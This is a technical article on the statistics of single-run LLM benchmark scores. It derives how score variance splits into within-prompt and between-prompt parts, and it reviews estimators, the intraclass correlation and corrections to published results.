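# Sampling variance in single-generation LLM benchmark scores: the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the error

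## What a benchmark score estimates and where chance enters

A benchmark for a large language model is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and engineers and buyers use them to choose between models. A score is usually the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, based on a single attempt at each. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same questions gives a slightly different percentage. A different set of questions of the same kind would also change the score. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating how much either kind of chance can move an average, but evaluators of language models were slow to adopt them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that published results often put the highest score in bold without testing whether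 chance alone could explain the lead.

### From answers to a score

The evaluator sends the model a prompt, which here means one benchmark question or task, not one of several wordings of it. The model writes an answer, and a check marks it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of these marks over all the prompts.

The check may compare the model's final answer with a known solution or run the answer as a program. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted Python programs from 16 models to the official judge of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The verdict "Accepted" counted as 1, and anything else counted as 0, including a wrong result, a crash, a program that ran too long or a reply with no code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, the model works as an agent, reading files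 and running commands over many steps. Automated tests then check its repair, and the whole episode is scored as a single 0 or 1.

Some benchmarks give partial credit, and some use a second language model as the grader. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of public AI evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to weigh graders that can give different verdicts on the same answer against graders that apply fixed rules. With fixed rules, nearly all the chance in a score comes from the model's answers and the choice of prompts.

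A generation is one sampled answer to one prompt, and a run is one pass over the benchmark with one generation per prompt. Papers on coding agents often call the score pass@1, the probability of solving a task in a single attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers who report pass@1 do only one run and give the fraction of tasks it solved.

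### Why the same prompt can get two different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. The software divides the model's raw token scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero.

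A single different token near the start can change the rest of the answer. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated attempts by the same coding agent at the same task and found that the attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to quite different strategies.

Some leaderboards rely on greedy decoding to remove this variation, but it changes the behaviour under test and does not make the output fully repeatable. NAAIMES warns that answers still vary at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its servers. Some current models do not allow greedy decoding at all, so evaluators have to accept that their answers will vary. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, users must set that model's temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers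 to omit temperature, top-p and top-k.

### The pass probability

When a model's answers to a prompt vary, its ability to solve that prompt is described by a probability rather than a yes or no. The pass probability of prompt i, written p_i, is the chance that a given model, at given sampling settings, answers the prompt correctly on one generation. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat p_i as a measure of how difficult the prompt is for that model, since a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. Changing the temperature can also change p_i.

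Consider a benchmark of 500 prompts and a model with the following pass probabilities:

| Number of prompts | Pass probability | Expected number solved in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 (always solved) | 200 |
| 200 | 0.5 (solved half the time) | 100 |
| 100 | 0 (never solved) | 0 |
| 500 in all | | 300 |

The expected score is 300 out of 500, or 60%, but an actual run will seldom match it exactly. With the same prompts, the same model might solve 93 of the 200 middle prompts in one run and score 58.6%, then solve 108 of them in the next and score 61.6%.

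Nobody observes the pass probabilities directly. One generation per prompt gives a zero or a one for each prompt, and many different sets of pass probabilities could have produced the same results and the same score. A model that always solves 300 of the prompts and never solves the other 200 also scores 60%, on every run. A model with a 60% chance on each of the 500 prompts has the same expected score, but its scores vary more from run to run than those in the example.

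Real benchmarks fall at various points along this range. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 LeetCode problems five times at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 79.7% of the problems. The model in the example would do so on only about 62.5% of its prompts, so it is less consistent than the typical model in that experiment. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 generations per prompt at temperature 0.7 and found pass probabilities spread all the way from 0 to 1 on three benchmarks that require harder reasoning or exact instruction-following. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the pass probabilities clustered more closely around 0 and 1.

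An evaluator can also compute scores other than the average mark from repeated answers. Pass@2 counts a prompt as solved if at least one of two attempts succeeds, so each middle prompt in the example has a three-in-four chance of being solved, and the expected score rises to 70%. Because pass@2 measures a different quantity, this 70% is not directly comparable to another model's 60% average.

### Variance, standard error and the 95% interval

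The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely it scatters. For one of the middle prompts, the mark is 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.5, so the mark is always 0.5 away from the mean and the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. A prompt that the model always solves, or never solves, has a variance of zero.

When random quantities are independent, their variances add. The 200 middle prompts contribute 200 × 0.25 = 50 and the remaining 300 contribute nothing, so the variance of the number of prompts solved is 50. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 7.1 prompts, which is 1.4 percentage points on a 500-prompt benchmark.

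The standard deviation of an estimate is called its standard error. It is the typical distance between the score an evaluator gets and the quantity the score estimates. For an average over many independent prompts, the possible scores roughly follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. In the example, that range is 57.2% to 62.8%.

An evaluator with one result reports a 95% confidence interval, which is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If many evaluators built intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. Evaluators do not know the pass probabilities, so they must also estimate the standard error from data.

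A standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One configuration, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym software harness at temperature 0.6, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Its worst run scored 21.4% and its best 26.4%, and a researcher who ran it only once could have published either figure. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

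### Two targets for one score

All of these calculations keep the prompts the same and vary only the answers. Whether that is the right way to think about the error depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Sometimes an evaluator cares only about the specific prompts in a benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the case of a mathematician who wants to know how many problems on a list of specific open problems a model will solve. It also gives the case of a driving theory test with public questions, where the learner needs to know only those questions. The quantity of interest is then the model's expected score on exactly these prompts, called the fixed-benchmark target. In the example, it is 60%.

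More often, the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger population. Someone who looks up a model's score on SWE-bench Verified rarely cares about those 500 problems in particular and wants to know how well the model will repair other software. The quantity of interest is then the population target, the mean accuracy μ, which is the average pass probability over all prompts of the kind that the benchmark samples. Miller builds on this target by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from an unseen and infinite "super-population". Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for a wider audience, argues that the real object of interest is the average over this "question universe", and that the observed average is only a means of estimating it.

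The choice of target determines which randomness counts as error. Under the fixed-benchmark target, the mix of easy and hard prompts is fixed, so the only error comes from chance in the answers. Under the population target, the mix also depends on chance. Suppose the population holds always-solved, half-solved and never-solved prompts in the proportions 2:2:1, as in the example. A second benchmark of 500 prompts from the same source might contain 210, 195 and 95 of them. Its expected score is 61.5%, compared with 60% for the population, and even a thousand generations per prompt would not remove that difference. The total variance is the sum of the variance from drawing the prompts and the variance from generating the answers.

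Wang isolates the second kind of luck with 100 true-or-false questions and two models that never vary their answers. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, so B will beat A on these questions every time. But if a model gets half of all the questions in the population right, its number of correct answers varies from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is weak evidence that B is better in general.

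Official guidance has begun to ask evaluators to say whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed benchmark or across a wider population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a report by the US standards institute NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy may differ significantly while their generalized accuracy does not.

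The two contributions go by several names in the literature:

| Source | Luck of the answers | Luck of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | within-prompt variance | between-prompt variance |
| Wang | prediction noise | data noise |
| Zhou and colleagues | aleatoric component | epistemic component |
| Miller | mean conditional variance | variance of the conditional mean |

In Miller's terms, the conditional mean is the average mark the model would get on one question over endless attempts. If marks are 0 or 1, this is the pass probability. The conditional variance measures how widely the marks on that question vary around the conditional mean.

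Evaluators disagree about how much the wider population of questions matters. Wang considers that population the proper target for most benchmarks and criticises Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the chance variation in the model's answers. Such intervals suit a reader who cares only about those tasks, but they are too narrow for anyone who treats the score as a measure of command-line skill, as most readers probably do.

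However, almost no benchmark is a random sample from a definable population. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, acknowledged that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation, and reported results for both targets. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) avoids the assumption by estimating "finite-bank" accuracy, the accuracy on a given bank of questions. This is sound when the bank itself is what matters, but the resulting interval does not account for questions outside it.

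## How the variance splits into a within-prompt and a between-prompt part

A score's variance has a within-prompt part, which comes from the answers, and a between-prompt part, which comes from the choice of prompts. Treating both the prompts and the answers to each prompt as random gives a formula for each part, and the derivation shows which assumptions the formulas need.

### The two-level model

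Zhang and colleagues describe a benchmark score as the result of two random steps. First, each prompt gets a pass probability p_i from a difficulty distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The language model then answers the prompt k times, and each answer is a Bernoulli draw that scores 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise.

The difficulty distribution can have any shape. Its mean and variance, like the pass probabilities, are specific to one model at one set of sampling settings.

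The score is the sum of all the marks divided by their number, nk. Each mark has expected value μ, so the score does too. More generations can make the score more precise, but they do not change its expected value.

### Deriving the formula

Let S_i be the number of correct answers among the k generations on prompt i. The score is the sum of the S_i divided by nk. Dividing a random quantity by a constant divides its variance by the square of that constant, so

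Var(score) = Var(S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n) / (n²k²).

The next step assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Independence lets the variances add, and the common distribution makes all n of them equal:

Var(score) = Var(S_i) / (nk²).

Zhang and colleagues concede that this assumption may fail in practice, since several prompts can share a source or a subject.

The law of total variance then splits Var(S_i) in two. In the formula below, E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "for a given value of":

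Var(S_i) = E[Var(S_i | p_i)] + Var(E[S_i | p_i]).

The first term is the variance of the count on a single prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the variance of the expected count across prompts. The law holds for any random quantity with a finite variance, so this step adds no assumption about the benchmark. It follows from writing the difference between S_i and its overall mean as (S_i − kp_i) + (kp_i − kμ). Squaring and averaging this sum gives the two terms of the law plus a cross term, which is zero because S_i − kp_i averages zero on every prompt.

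If every generation on a prompt has the same pass probability p_i, the expected count is kp_i. Each mark is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p_i(1−p_i). If the k generations are also independent given p_i, the variance of the count is kp_i(1−p_i). Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider could violate this assumption by caching answers or changing the served model partway through.

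Averaging over prompts, with w for the mean of p_i(1−p_i), gives

Var(S_i) = kw + k²σ²,

and dividing by nk² gives the result:

**Var(score) = w/(nk) + σ²/n.**

The within-prompt part is w/(nk) and the between-prompt part is σ²/n. The number of generations per prompt, k, appears only in the within-prompt part because all k answers to a prompt share its difficulty. If the benchmark happens to contain too many hard prompts, answering each one ten times doesn't correct the resulting error in the score.

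It remains to express w in terms of μ and σ². The mean of p_i² is σ² + μ², by the definition of variance, so

w = μ − (σ² + μ²) = μ(1−μ) − σ².

Under the fixed-benchmark target, the p_i are constants and the between-prompt part drops out. The variance is then w/(nk), with w averaged over the n prompts in the benchmark. This formula requires only that the answers be independent, both within a prompt and across prompts. The prompts need not be a random sample.

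### The example in numbers

In the 500-prompt example, two fifths of the prompts have a pass probability of 1, two fifths have 0.5 and one fifth have 0. The mean is μ = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. The mean of p_i² is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.50, so σ² = 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14. Only the half-solved prompts contribute to w, which is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With one generation per prompt, the formula gives:

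| Part | Variance per prompt | Variance of the score, in squared points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| Between-prompt | 0.14 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| Total | 0.24 | 4.8 | 2.19 |

The variances add, but the standard errors do not: 1.41 and 1.67 combine to 2.19, well short of their sum.

The 1.41 points are the run-to-run scatter found earlier by counting the half-solved prompts, and they are the whole error under the fixed-benchmark target. The 1.67 points are how much the expected score typically varies between sets of 500 prompts, so a second benchmark with an expected score of 61.5% would not be unusual. The population target includes both parts, which raises the error to 2.19 points and widens a 95% interval centred on 60% from 57.2–62.8% to 55.7–64.3%.

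### One run already contains both parts

With k = 1, the formula simplifies. The variance of the score is (w + σ²)/n, and since w = μ(1−μ) − σ², the σ² cancels:

Var(score) = μ(1−μ)/n.

The total variance does not depend on how it divides between the two parts. Each mark is 0 or 1, so squaring it leaves it unchanged. The mean of the squared marks is therefore μ, and the variance of the marks is μ − μ² for any pass probabilities with mean μ.

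The square root of μ(1−μ)/n is the usual binomial standard error. Miller gives it, with the observed score in place of μ, as the error bar for questions marked right or wrong. An evaluator with a single run and a score of 60% can calculate a standard error of 2.19 points without knowing σ² or w.

The binomial error bar already includes the randomness of the answers, so adding the scatter between repeated runs counts that randomness twice. An evaluator who thinks the binomial formula covers only the choice of prompts might combine its 2.19 points in quadrature with a measured scatter of 1.41 points. The result would be 2.61 points, which is 19% too wide.

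Scores from repeated runs on the same prompts vary less than the binomial formula predicts, unless every prompt has the same pass probability. For the coding agent that averaged 23.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.4 points between runs. This gap is expected when the prompts stay the same and differ in difficulty. NIST therefore treats the usual error bar (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) as valid for the wider population of questions but too wide for the fixed benchmark.

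The cancellation fails if the benchmark awards partial credit. The variance still splits into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, but squaring a fractional mark such as 0.7 makes it smaller, so the total falls below μ(1−μ)/n. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the binomial formula even for scores with fractional marks, which tends to make the error bars too wide. The cancellation also fails when there are k > 1 generations per prompt, because μ(1−μ)/(nk) is correct only if all the pass probabilities are equal.

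The same cancellation means that a single run gives no information about the split. Suppose the model in the example and the two others with the same 60% average, one with equal chances on every prompt and one whose result on a given prompt never varies, each get a fresh random set of prompts and attempt each prompt once. Each model's results are then independent marks, each with a 60% chance of being 1. Since all three sets of results follow the same probability law, no analysis of them can tell the models apart. Zhou and colleagues list σ² and the error bar for a fixed benchmark among the quantities that nobody can estimate from one run.

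A second generation per prompt is enough to tell the three models apart. The two marks would agree on about 80% of prompts for the model in the example, 52% for the model with the same chance of success on every prompt, and 100% for the model that never varies.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the split as a single number. It is the share of single-generation variance that lies between prompts:

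ICC = σ²/(σ² + w) = σ²/(μ(1−μ)).

In the example, the ICC is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58. It is also the ordinary correlation between two marks on the same prompt, since the marks share only p_i. When marks are 0 or 1, the ICC is the difference between the chance of passing a randomly chosen prompt again after a pass and the chance of passing it after a failure. In the example, these chances are 83% and 25%, a difference of 58 percentage points.

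Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that evaluators should report the ICC alongside accuracy. They tested AI agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, mostly with 64 attempts per question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 with web search reached 44.2% and 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent and recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too.

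The formula gives little support for that rule. Under the population target, the total variance at a given accuracy is μ(1−μ)/n whatever the ICC, so the ICC has no effect on the standard error of a single run. With a low ICC, though, repetition would remove more of the error.

An agent with a higher ICC can also have a less steady score. Multiplying each agent's μ(1−μ) by one minus its ICC gives a within-prompt variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. On the 26 questions of that level, GPT-5's score would therefore vary by about 5.9 points from run to run and GPT-4o's by about 4.1. GPT-4o's score varies less because it fails nearly every question. GPT-5 still has the higher ICC because the ICC is the between-prompt share of the total variance, and GPT-5's between-prompt variance exceeds GPT-4o's by a larger factor than its within-prompt variance does.

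### How the spread of difficulty sets the split

For a given mean accuracy, the split depends only on how widely the pass probabilities spread around the mean. If they are all equal, σ² is zero and all the variance lies within prompts. Wang gives the example of a model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options, where every pass probability is 0.25. If every pass probability is 0 or 1, the model's result on a given prompt never varies, so w is zero and all the variance lies between prompts.

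Miller works through an intermediate case, where every pass probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The mean of p_i is 1/2, and the mean of p_i² is 1/3, the area under the curve p² from 0 to 1. The between-prompt variance is therefore σ² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is w = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so two thirds of the total variance lies within prompts.

Many other shapes belong to the beta family, a set of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a+b). When a + b is large, the pass probabilities bunch around the mean, and when a and b are both below 1, they pile up near 0 and 1. The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1−μ)/(a+b+1). Dividing by μ(1−μ), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) does for repeated attempts at a set of problems, gives

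ICC = 1/(a+b+1).

The uniform case is Beta(1, 1), with an ICC of 1/3. If a = μ and b = 1 − μ, the parameters add up to 1 and the ICC is 1/2, so the within-prompt and between-prompt parts of the variance are equal for any mean accuracy μ. The table compares these shapes, using a mean of 0.60 wherever the shape allows it.

| Pass probabilities | μ | σ² | w | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
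| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Beta(0.6, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| The example | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| All 0 or 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |

Wang found that Beta(μ, 1−μ) fits the accuracies of individual questions well. This makes an even split a reasonable first guess, but it probably understates the between-prompt share for any one model, because Wang fitted the curves to pooled answers from several models with similar overall accuracy. Pooling makes a question that one model always solves and another never solves look like one of medium difficulty, which shrinks the spread of accuracies. The same data suggest that a + b tends to fall as models improve, so that better models have pass probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

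Zhou and colleagues measured a median ICC of 0.744 for individual models on their LeetCode problems. This corresponds to an a + b of only 0.34. The ICC ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, on the same problems and with nearly the same settings, so an evaluator cannot look up a benchmark's ICC and apply it to a new model.

Accuracy does not determine the split either. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, and their performance varied more between questions. For a single model that scores 83% on both tasks, σ² and w add up to 0.141 on each, so the task with more variance between its questions must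 have less within them.

Two models can also have the same split but differ in other ways. A beta distribution with a = 0.43 and b = 0.29 has the same μ, σ² and w as the example, so the average score has the same standard error. But the expected pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is 85% for the beta distribution and 80% for the example. The example's is lower because a fifth of its prompts are impossible for the model, whereas every prompt has some chance of success under the beta distribution.

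### Where the formula comes from

The mathematics is much older than language models. Statisticians in many fields study grouped measurements, and they call the variances within and between groups variance components. Ronald Fisher gave the intraclass correlation a chapter in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. According to *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020), Skellam first used a beta distribution for a varying chance of success in 1948, and Williams applied the idea to toxicology in 1975. Animals from one litter tend to respond alike, as answers to one prompt do. Toxicologists still use the same 1/(1+a+b) for the correlation within a group, as in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*.

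In 1963, the psychologists Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory, a broader version of the split that measures how much each feature of a test or rating, such as the choice of raters or test items, contributes to its error. Zhou and colleagues identify the two-part split as the simplest design in that theory, with repeated runs as the only such feature.

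Miller brought the split to language model evaluation in November 2024, writing the variance of a score as the sum of the variance of the conditional means and the average conditional variance, divided by n. This formula applies to marks of any kind. Miller also showed that averaging K answers per question divides the conditional variance by K, so Zhang and colleagues understate this work when they describe its treatment of repeated generations as mainly conceptual. In February 2025 they published the formula for marks of 0 and 1 as their Lemma 2.1, with a full proof. They added the explicit expression in μ and σ² and measurements on real benchmarks.

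Later work has added more components. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses generalizability theory to include the wording of the instructions, the temperature and the choice of language model used as judge, all of which the two-part formula holds fixed. Holding them fixed matters little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the estimate and wording under 3%. But on a safety benchmark that used three judge models, the choice of judge alone accounted for 44% of the variance.

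## Estimating the two parts from repeated generations

With at least two generations per prompt, an evaluator can estimate both parts of the variance from a few averages. The data form a table of 0s and 1s with n rows, one for each prompt, and k columns, one for each generation.

### From the table of marks to w and σ²

1. For each prompt, divide the number of correct answers by k. This is the prompt mean p̂_i, an estimate of the pass probability p_i. The average of the prompt means is the score.
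2. Estimate the within-prompt variance. ŵ is the average over prompts of k/(k−1) · p̂_i(1−p̂_i).
3. Find the sample variance of the prompt means, s²(p̂), by adding up their squared distances from the score and dividing by n−1.
4. Estimate the between-prompt variance as σ̂² = s²(p̂) − ŵ/k.
5. Estimate the ICC as σ̂²/(σ̂² + ŵ).

Zhou and colleagues use these formulas for their LeetCode data, but the method comes from the classical analysis of variance. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* (Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues, 2012) gives the textbook version, which starts from a mean square between groups (here k · s²(p̂)) and a mean square within groups (here ŵ). Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by k gives σ̂². Both ŵ and σ̂² are unbiased, meaning that their averages over many repetitions of the experiment equal the true values.

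The factor k/(k−1) in step 2 is needed because p̂(1−p̂) underestimates p(1−p) on average, especially when there are few runs. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time, so p(1−p) is 0.25, and the evaluator runs it twice. Half the time the two marks agree, and p̂(1−p̂) is zero. Otherwise p̂ is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value, and multiplying by k/(k−1) = 2 corrects it to 0.25. With k = 1 the factor's denominator is zero, so the formula needs at least two runs.

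With two generations per prompt, ŵ is half the fraction of prompts on which the two marks differ. The model in the 500-prompt example would get different marks on about 20% of its prompts, so ŵ would be about 0.10, which matches the true w.

For partial credit, the evaluator replaces the expression in step 2 with the sample variance of the k marks on each prompt. The evaluator must also decide how to handle missing answers. When five requests to GPT-4.1 about one LeetCode problem returned nothing, Zhou and colleagues dropped that problem for all 16 models to keep the table complete. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as failures because a user would experience them that way. That is reasonable, but ŵ then includes the service's unreliability as well as the model's randomness.

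### A table worked by hand

Suppose a model answers six prompts four times each:

| Prompt | Marks | p̂ | 4/3 · p̂(1−p̂) | Squared distance of p̂ from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| D | 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| E | 0 0 0 1 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.085 |
| F | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Sum | 13 correct | 3.25 | 0.917 | 0.802 |

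The score is 3.25/6, or 54.2%. The within-prompt variance is ŵ = 0.917/6 ≈ 0.153. The sample variance of the prompt means is s²(p̂) = 0.802/5 ≈ 0.160, and subtracting ŵ/4 ≈ 0.038 leaves a between-prompt variance of σ̂² ≈ 0.122. The ICC is 0.122/(0.122 + 0.153) ≈ 0.44.

The within-prompt part of the score's variance is ŵ/(nk) = 0.153/24 ≈ 0.0064, and the between-prompt part is σ̂²/n = 0.122/6 ≈ 0.0204. Their sum is 0.0267, and its square root gives a standard error of about 16.4 points. Under the fixed-benchmark target, only the within-prompt part counts, so the standard error is 8.0 points.

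The estimates ŵ and σ̂² add up to 0.275, while μ̂(1−μ̂) ≈ 0.248. The difference is the estimated variance of the score, 0.0267. It arises because the observed score μ̂ is an uncertain estimate of μ, which makes μ̂(1−μ̂) smaller than μ(1−μ) on average. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, the difference is negligible.

Wang found that corrections for the number of prompts always made the estimates less accurate, so step 3 divides by n instead of n−1. In this small table, dividing by n lowers s²(p̂) from 0.160 to 0.134. With 500 prompts, it lowers s²(p̂) by only 0.2%.

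### Why the raw variance of the prompt means is too large

Step 4 is needed because s²(p̂) overestimates σ² on average. Each prompt mean differs from the prompt's true pass probability by chance, which spreads the prompt means further apart than the pass probabilities. The variance of a mean of k marks is p_i(1−p_i)/k, which averages w/k over the prompts, so the expected value of s²(p̂) is σ² + w/k. In the 500-prompt example, σ² is 0.14, but s²(p̂) would average 0.19 with two generations per prompt and 0.16 with five.

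Adding prompts does not remove this bias, because it only brings s²(p̂) closer to its expected value, which is still σ² + w/k. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each prompt correctly, so the true between-prompt variance is zero. With two generations per prompt, s²(p̂) would still approach 0.12 as the number of prompts grew, and the uncorrected ICC would approach 0.33.

The bias is visible in published results. Mustahsan and colleagues take the variance of the task means as their between-task variance, without subtracting anything. Their ICCs for GAIA fall as the number of trials per question rises. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean and advise at least 32 trials for complex reasoning tasks.

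Most of the decline comes from the missing correction. Since their ICC is s²(p̂)/(s²(p̂) + ŵ), the ratio ICC/(1−ICC) equals s²(p̂)/ŵ, and subtracting 1/k from it gives the corrected ratio σ̂²/ŵ. Applying this to their figures gives:

| GAIA level and model | Published, 2 trials | Published, 64 trials | Corrected, 2 trials | Corrected, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.558 |
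| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.199 | 0.296 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.686 | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.627 |

In five of the six rows, the corrected result from two trials per question is within 0.02 of the corrected result from 64 trials. The exception is GPT-4o on level 3, where two trials per question yield only a few successes.

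Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. Wang treated the variances calculated from all the answers as the truth and tried to recover them from five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated between-prompt variance of the difference between two models had a relative error of about 70%, even when Wang resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000.

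The bias is so severe in that test because the same problems tend to be hard for similar models. The difference between their pass probabilities therefore varies little across problems, while the sampling noise in both models' answers remains. Skipping the correction causes much less bias for a single model with a high ICC.

### The total variance, and how to count part of it twice

Under the population target, an evaluator who wants only a standard error doesn't need to separate the two parts. The expected value of s²(p̂) is σ² + w/k, and dividing that by n gives exactly the variance of the score, so s²(p̂)/n estimates the whole variance directly. In the six-prompt table it is 0.160/6 ≈ 0.0267, the same total as before. Miller recommends this calculation for repeated answers, averaging the marks on each question and then computing the standard error from the question means.

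Zhang and colleagues suggest a different calculation. They insert the uncorrected s²(p̂) into both terms of their variance formula, which gives

(μ̂ − μ̂² − s²(p̂))/(nk) + s²(p̂)/n.

The second term already estimates the whole variance, so anything in the first term is surplus. On a benchmark of reasonable size, the bracket averages about w − w/k, which makes the surplus w(k−1)/(nk²). For the 500-prompt example:

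| Generations per prompt | Correct standard error, in points | Plug-in standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 1.70 |

With one generation per prompt, the formula gives the correct total but splits it incorrectly. The first term is zero, apart from a tiny negative remainder, so the formula estimates the within-prompt part as zero for every model, even if the model's answers vary.

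The surplus makes little difference at the 50 generations per prompt that Zhang and colleagues used. If they used the plug-in formula, the effect would be largest for the model Ministral 8B on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about written stories. They give a standard error of 0.91 points there, and the correct figure would be about 0.88. A large k makes the surplus relatively small only when prompts differ in difficulty. If every prompt had the same pass probability, the plug-in variance at k = 50 would be nearly double the correct one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a bootstrap that resamples both the prompts and the answers to each prompt has the same surplus.

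### When the between-prompt estimate is negative

The estimate σ̂² can be negative, even though a variance cannot, because it is a difference between two estimates. This happens when the prompt means vary less than random variation in the answers alone would be expected to produce. For example, if every prompt gets one pass and one failure, all the prompt means are 0.5, so s²(p̂) is zero. The within-prompt estimate ŵ is 0.5, so σ̂² is 0 − 0.5/2 = −0.25.

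Usually a negative value means that the true σ² is small and chance has pushed the estimate below zero. Medical researchers also get negative estimates when they study patients grouped by clinic. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention* attributes them to sampling error and sets them to zero. A negative value can also mean that the statistical model behind the formula is wrong. *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots* notes that negatively correlated measurements can produce a negative variance estimate. In a benchmark, this could happen if the software showed the LLM its earlier answer and asked for a different one, which would make marks on the same prompt less alike than marks on different prompts.

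Negative estimates are unlikely on benchmarks that mix easy and hard prompts. Zhou and colleagues found none among their 16 models. When they recalculated the estimates on random subsets of 30 problems, 0.6% of the draws gave a σ̂² of zero or less.

Setting a negative variance estimate to zero is common, but it can mislead readers who do not know it was done. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of scores given by language-model judges and sets negative estimates to zero. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, it lists the variance between generations as 0.000 for two of the five models and concludes that stronger models give more deterministic answers. A zero obtained this way shows that the variance was too small for the experiment to detect, which is weaker evidence than observing no variation.

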